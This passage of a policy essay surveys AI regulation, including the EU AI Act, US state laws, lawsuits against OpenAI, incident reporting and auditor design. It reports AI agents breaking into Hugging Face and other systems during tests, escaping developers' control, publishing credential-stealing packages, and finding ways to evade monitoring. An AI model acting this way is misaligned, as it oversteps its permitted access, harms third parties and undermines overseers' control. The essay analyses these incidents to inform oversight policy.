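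The employer that buys the tool is the deployer and has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about the tool. An employer that turned a general writing assistant into a recruitment tool would become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

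The provider largely decides how the Act classifies its system by stating the system's purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this approach. A system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system that only makes a machine more convenient does not qualify. This makes the law more predictable but rewards companies for describing their products modestly.

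Most of these duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, published in the EU's official journal nine days earlier, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment bodies. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect first, although supporters of use rules often present those rules as the simpler option. Rules for dozens of uses require dozens of standards, as well as officials in each country who can apply them.

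According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, every provider of a high-risk system still needs a plan for monitoring it after sale, and the Commission must publish a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. Monitoring catches some of what a single assessment misses. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can certify an AI agent for tools that do not exist at the time of the test, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead. The EU requires both assessment and monitoring, which seems sensible for a product whose underlying model may change every few weeks.

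One of the Act's newer rules, in force since 2 December 2026, forbids people to use AI to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It also forbids companies to market a system that foreseeably produces such images unless they have taken reasonable technical precautions against it. Lawmakers started from a harmful use but also regulated the design of the system, probably because such images take seconds to make and police cannot catch everyone who makes them.

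### Japan and South Korea

Japan has chosen a much lighter law. In May 2025, its parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use, which set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give advice, but the act contains no fines. Japan relies on existing privacy, copyright and criminal laws to deal with harmful uses, and on companies' willingness to follow official guidance. That may work for large Japanese firms, which have close relations with ministries, but a foreign developer could ignore the advice without breaking any rule in the act.

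South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's law. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies that offer such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and, where technically possible, explain the main reasons for a result. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million for a comparable breach in the EU. South Korea's government said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

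South Korea's act regulates use, but it also imposes safety duties on the developers of very large models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### How liability changes behaviour

Liability leaves a company free to choose its own precautions but makes bad choices more expensive. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on isolating its test computers and cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 2%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.08 × $50 million = $4 million, so it is worth buying. A developer that must pay for the whole accident will buy it. If victims would win only 40% of the time, the precaution saves the developer an expected $1.6 million, and taking the risk is cheaper.

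A court could correct this by multiplying damages by 1/0.4, or 2.5. American juries can sometimes award punitive damages, but they do so to punish serious misconduct, not to make up for cases that victims lose.

The liability rule also matters. In a negligence case, victims must show that the company took less than reasonable care, so a court would have to decide whether a sensible developer would have spent the $2 million. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, and victims only have to prove that the activity or a defect in the product harmed them. The court then doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable, a technical question it may answer badly. As Shavell's conditions imply, neither rule works well if the company cannot pay or the victims cannot trace the harm to it.

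### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It seeks damages, court orders and up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

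Four of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI concern deceptive or unfair trade practices. The others allege negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product-liability counts as the most consequential. American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to defective products but not to services, and they have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

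Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policy.

None of these suits has reached a judgment on whether OpenAI broke the law. The closest guide is the private Florida lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In 2025, the judge allowed product-liability claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead but left the free-speech question open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

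California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is more unusual because the harm came from a test rather than a product customers were using. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has acknowledged. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, and neither the break-in nor this account of it is seriously in dispute.

Bonta's claims about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over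 hacking risks*, 2026).

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the state seems to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The objection is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, but those incidents were much smaller. If OpenAI ignored warnings about its own failures, similar failures at other companies would not excuse it.

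The fines would probably matter less than a court order. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

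His request for changes relies partly on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. California's courts have been fairly receptive to this doctrine. In 2017 an appeals court there largely upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Neither case involved a risk from software that the defendant was still testing.

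If Bonta wins, California will have regulated a developer's internal testing through laws that aren't specific to AI. Liability can reach testing because it applies to harm caused at any stage of a model's development. But the order would bind only OpenAI and come long after the break-in, and a judge with no background in AI might have to decide how to isolate a test network.

Federal computer-crime law is a less certain route. It generally requires intentional access to a computer, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when an agent gains access against its developer's wishes. LawAI published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* alongside a proposal that Congress extend the law to developers whose recklessness leads their agents to break into computers.

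### Who must report an incident, and how quickly

Regulators and victims can act only on harm they know about. Incident reports are supposed to provide that information, but few governments required them until recently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. California's reporting rules took effect in January 2026, and New York's start in January 2027.

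| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the authority where the incident happened, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
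| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems also require follow-up after an incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which makes a two-day deadline realistic. The provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once notified of the incident, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. In California, a developer only has to describe the incident briefly, say when it happened and why the law covers it, and note any link to internal use. LawAI found nothing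 in SB 53 that lets the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't change it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

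On a literal reading of EU law, the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, even though it was one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not legally count as critical infrastructure, and LawAI sees no public evidence of a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects.

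The Commission has tried to solve this by interpretation. Its guidelines and the code of practice both treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Both mention a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can count when the model is the attacker. Neither document binds a court, although LawAI considers them the most authoritative reading available.

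It is also uncertain whether the duty covers models that are not on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI launched it during the incident. The Act covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", so LawAI thinks Sol's role brought the whole incident within the rules. The rules might not have covered an identical attack by internal models alone.

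OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly responsible. A company acting in good faith could read the definition and conclude either that it had to report an incident or that it didn't.

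California's definition is narrower still. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm to have already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubts that a developer could ever judge that with confidence. New York's amended law largely follows California's definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would often not apply.

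LawAI recommends that California list events an outsider could recognise, such as stolen weights, an escape from a developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report even if no one was hurt. LawAI would also cover near misses and require developers to maintain reasonable systems for detecting incidents. Detection matters because every deadline starts only when the company knows something has happened, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its own break-ins. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control.

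Developers may still hesitate to report, because a report can become evidence against them. In American aviation, pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. LawAI suggests something similar for the EU, where a report already does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The protection should probably cover only the act of reporting, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. In his suit, Bonta treats the gap between 80 incidents and 27 as evidence of deception. This encourages companies to be open, but also gives their lawyers a reason to define "incident" as narrowly as possible.

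### People who ignore the rules

Rules on use do little to stop a person who intends to commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company hosting a model can search its records for misuse afterwards. An analyst who reads hundreds of requests from one account can understand what the user is trying to do far better than a model that must judge each request immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This is a good answer for hosted models, but not for weights that people download and run themselves.

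It also assumes that the authorities can catch the criminal before the damage becomes too great. Although Wang and colleagues consider general-purpose models a poor target for regulation, they accept that some harms are so severe and irreversible that governments have to act in advance, as they do with nuclear power. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules on use cannot deal with the danger, the danger is severe and plausibly comes from the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. They suggest that help with biological weapons might qualify.

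### Small businesses and hidden faults

Rules on use apply to many more companies than rules on developers. If 100,000 employers each spent $5,000 assessing their hiring tools, the total would be $500 million. If five developers each spent $20 million on safety, the total would be a fifth of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the costs of rules on use would discourage businesses from adopting AI at all. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes with approval the view that rules based on use sound friendly to markets but often cover far more of the economy.

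The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes the opposite view in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. It argues that start-ups building models cannot afford the lawyers that large companies use to handle complicated rules. The firm invests in such start-ups, so it has an interest in moving the burden elsewhere. Both sides have a point about cost, and which side is right depends on where a rule sets its threshold. A rule could exempt every start-up by covering only the five largest developers, or reach almost everyone by covering every employer with a chatbot.

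The two kinds of spending also buy different things, since a developer's tests would not reveal that one employer had set up its hiring tool in a way that rejected older applicants. The EU has tried to reduce the burden without giving up the checks. Its July amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use simplified quality management, which only the smallest could use before.

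A deployer may also be unable to find or fix a fault in the model. If a rented model gives a shop's customers false information about refunds, the shop can add a filter or change the model's instructions, but it cannot retrain the model. Liability could in principle pass the cost back to the developer. American law holds a component's supplier liable if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the final product. This rule is easier to apply to a faulty brake, which an engineer can remove and examine, than to a model. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the component itself, so a court would have to work out what each company altered and how the change led to the harm.

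Developers have another defence, because courts seldom hold a company responsible for harm it could not have foreseen. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues do not think this should excuse AI developers altogether, because developers keep control over important parts of their models and have substantial market power. Unlike a telephone maker, the maker of a hosted model can observe how people use it and change it the same day.

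### Preparing society for harmful uses

Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors replied more broadly to these objections in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less practical as more companies learn to build them, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They concluded that governments should also reduce the damage a given capability does once it is widely available.

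Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation measures by when they take effect. A country can make a harmful use less likely, prevent an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage if one does. Against cyberattacks on a power grid, that might mean prosecuting hackers, repairing software flaws quickly, and keeping backup systems and spare generators. None of these measures requires officials to know which model the attacker used, so they also work against attacks that use open-weight or stolen models. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation in addition to controls on models, not as a substitute.

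How much regulation at this stage can achieve depends on the danger. Making a biological weapon takes materials as well as information. Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would stop some attackers however good their AI was. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might weaken such barriers by finding ways to use materials that aren't regulated. Someone trying to break into a computer network faces no comparable physical barrier.

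Organizations defending against hackers have only a few months to fix their software before open models catch up with closed ones. A large bank could fix most of its software in that time, but a rural hospital that depends on old equipment and one technician probably could not.

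## Duties on the developer across all stages

Lawmakers can give the company that trains a frontier model duties that run from training until it withdraws the model, instead of choosing a single stage to regulate. Under most laws of this kind, the developer must write a safety framework, publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents, and it faces fines if it breaks its own promises. Some proposals also require an outside auditor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

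### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks instead of drug makers. A failure in a bank's internal processes may turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. The safety of a hosted AI model likewise depends continuously on the developer's filters, monitoring and staff, which is a reason for regulators to supervise the developer's routines as well as check individual models at a fixed point in time.

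Some dangers do not come from any single model, so a rule about the properties of models would not cover them. For example, a developer's best model might be a highly skilled agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Neither would necessarily worry a tester, but the two working together could be a serious risk. A developer might also guard an important algorithm badly, fail to vet new employees or quietly abolish an internal safety body.

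Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a report for every small change would be unworkable, but a narrow definition could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead make developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found. Between reports, a developer would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, even if the company didn't call the result a new model.

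Training compute is also hard to count, because the total depends on which operations are included. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the artificial data and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with it, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would apply only if the artificial data is counted. A company's annual spending is easier for legislators to understand, though companies can also dispute how it is calculated. A developer could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

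The essay leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences that governments impose on nuclear power plants.

### Dangerous models from small developers

The main objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading American models at the time. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the usual American threshold. DeepSeek said the computing for the final training run cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research.

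Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread this way, and say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would still regulate the largest developers, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This reply is reasonable as long as others take time to catch up with the leading companies. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking suggests that this delay is useful but short.

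Revenue thresholds create another gap because they can miss well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to build superintelligence before selling any product. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, puts the company's value at $32 billion and notes that its website had about 320 words. The essay welcomes the bill's public register of developers as a way to find out who is working at the frontier. But the register would include only companies with more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent billions, kept all its models internal and sold nothing would not be listed.

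### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU has a lower threshold than the American laws. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, which partly answers the objection about small developers.

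The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model from theft. The code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these duties. A company that signs the code prepares a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The company examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. During development, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

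Before putting the model on the market, the developer writes a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It should get the report to the Commission's AI Office by launch. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months. It should also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

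The AI Office does not approve the report, so a company can submit it and launch the model on the same day. Most of the detail goes to officials, not the public. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and convince the Commission in some other way that it does.

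The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Developers that refuse can face the same fines as those that ignore an order to reduce a risk. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

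California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on public disclosure. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can satisfy this duty, and developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The leading companies already published such cards, so this part of the law probably adds little to their work.

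Large developers send the state the summaries on internal use described in earlier chapters, and they review their safety framework every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about their risks or their compliance with the framework. These frameworks used to be voluntary, but a developer that breaks a promise in its published framework now violates the law.

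SB 53 also protects whistleblowers in AI companies, a feature Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted when Newsom signed it. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. This matters more than it might in other industries, because staff are often the only people who can tell whether a developer follows its own framework.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It adds the register of large developers and an office in the Department of Financial Services to supervise them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Illinois has enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

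### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill goes further by adding compulsory auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July 2026 with support from the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. The U.S. House of Representatives text has three tiers, each with all the duties of the one before:

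- Any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when it deploys the model and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also register, publish a safety framework, report on internal use every three months and hire an auditor every year.
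- A very large developer, the $5 billion tier described in the first chapter, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that the government licenses.

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its framework, while the verification organisation has the harder job of deciding whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would cover internal use as well as release. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate changes first.

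If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain how it would respond. The verification organisation would have another week to judge whether that response was adequate, and the under secretary would receive the developer's full reply by 31 March. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have seven days to say so. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order.

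The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Developers that withheld information or skipped a report could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a 90-day breach could bring fines of up to $90 million. In California, the maximum for that breach would be $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation.

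The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The bill would also replace closely related state laws, which the next chapter covers.

The table uses the July text of the bill, which was still changing in late 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

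| Stage | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission at 10²⁵ operations; framework; lighter tests along the way | Published framework for large developers | As in California, plus registration | Registration and published framework for large developers |
| Internal use | Risk assessment under the code; the Act's own coverage is unclear | Review before extensive use; summary to the state every three months | As in California | Summary every three months; verification of the largest developers |
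| Release | Full evaluation and a report to the AI Office | Public report | Public report | Public report |
| After release | Monitoring, updated reports, incident reports | Incident reports; yearly framework review | Incident reports; yearly framework review | Incident reports; yearly framework review |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; tests by the Commission | Developer describes any use of outside assessors | As in California | Yearly audit; verification report every six months for the largest |
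| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Usually $1 million per violation per day |

### What the first year has produced

SB 53 was partly meant to ease the Collingridge dilemma by collecting evidence about risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

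So far, oversight of developers has relied more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions, but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

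In February 2026 a campaign group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such models, which the group said were missing. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. An outsider could not easily settle the dispute, because it was about what OpenAI had meant by its own wording.

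*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test and that SB 53 did not cover it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

AEI still considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the related argument that regular updates and reports create continuous oversight instead of one-time compliance. Both arguments are plausible, but the public has little data to test them, and the state's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. Singer and colleagues still treat some questions as open, including which companies these policies should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort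 the incident reports they receive.

### Standards that companies write themselves

Once a framework has legal force, the developer's lawyers have a reason to replace firm commitments with phrases such as "where appropriate", so that the company has fewer promises to break. Developers can also weaken a framework openly. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 would allow such a change as long as the company published its reasons.

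Government can reduce this problem by setting a minimum, as two proposals would do. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and require a yearly review of them. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state limit "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its successor without human input.

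A minimum standard helps only if it is strict enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer could halve the risk by spending $100 million, which would cut the expected loss by $10 billion. A court applying negligence law would consider whether the developer should have taken that precaution, but the bill's definition doesn't require verifiers to do so. The developer and its customers would also receive most of the benefits, while a disaster might harm people who had never used the model.

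### Who pays the auditor

Independent verification organisations put into practice an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has promoted for years. The government sets a goal and licenses private verifiers to check whether AI companies meet it. Each company must hire a verifier, and the verifiers compete to develop better methods. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing a single testing method in law. That flexibility is an advantage because AISI's hardest cyber range can become too easy within months.

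Competition could also favour lenient auditors, since the developer chooses and pays them. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment there. Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

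The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The FRONTIER Act includes some of them. It would bar yearly auditors and their clients from having a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The under secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. But the developer would still choose its own verifier, which the experiment did not allow.

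An example with invented figures shows why repeat checks matter. If a verifier writes a strict report, it has a 25% chance of losing a client worth $10 million, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If it writes a lenient one, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing a licence worth $40 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so it is better off being lenient. If repeat checks raised the chance of exposure to 10%, the expected loss from leniency would be $4 million, and the verifier would be better off being strict.

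Lawsuits would do little to discipline licensed verifiers, because the bill would protect them from claims over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave the under secretary as almost the only check on a careless verifier. Congress would at least get a yearly report from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, on whether the verification industry was competitive and independent.

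Independence will be difficult because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them move between AI companies and the groups that study those companies. By the time Singer and colleagues published their report, one of its authors had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. Even so, California Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He has also told agencies to speed up work on both.

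### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily adopted a form of continuous supervision. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering part of its work.

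A person inside the company can notice changes that happen between formal reports and ask about a model that nobody plans to release. Earlier outside work at OpenAI suggests this kind of access is useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

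The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Some redaction is necessary, because a report on weak security could help a thief. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction is justified or merely convenient for the company. The FRONTIER Act has a better arrangement, in which the developer explains each redaction in public and the under secretary can inspect the original.

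No law requires either company to continue, and assessors who expect to need access next year may hesitate to criticize harshly. Unlike bank examiners, they also cannot order a company to do anything. Six people would struggle to follow every experiment in a large company, even with AI to help them read the records.

### Turning a finding into a change

Bank supervision also shows what can happen when examiners find problems and nobody forces a bank to fix them. The Federal Reserve's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the power to act on them but moved too slowly.

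AI officials would often have no power to require corrections. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could tell a developer that its safeguards were inadequate and recommend changes. The developer would have to say what it intended to do and could be fined for lying about it, but the bill lists no penalty for openly rejecting the advice. The under secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but the bill leaves that decision to a future official.

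The bill would still give officials much better information than they have now. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and stolen weights, even if no one is harmed, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have required a report within 72 hours. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government could act only on large events. It could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe were imminent, and agents breaking into one company's datasets would probably not meet that standard.

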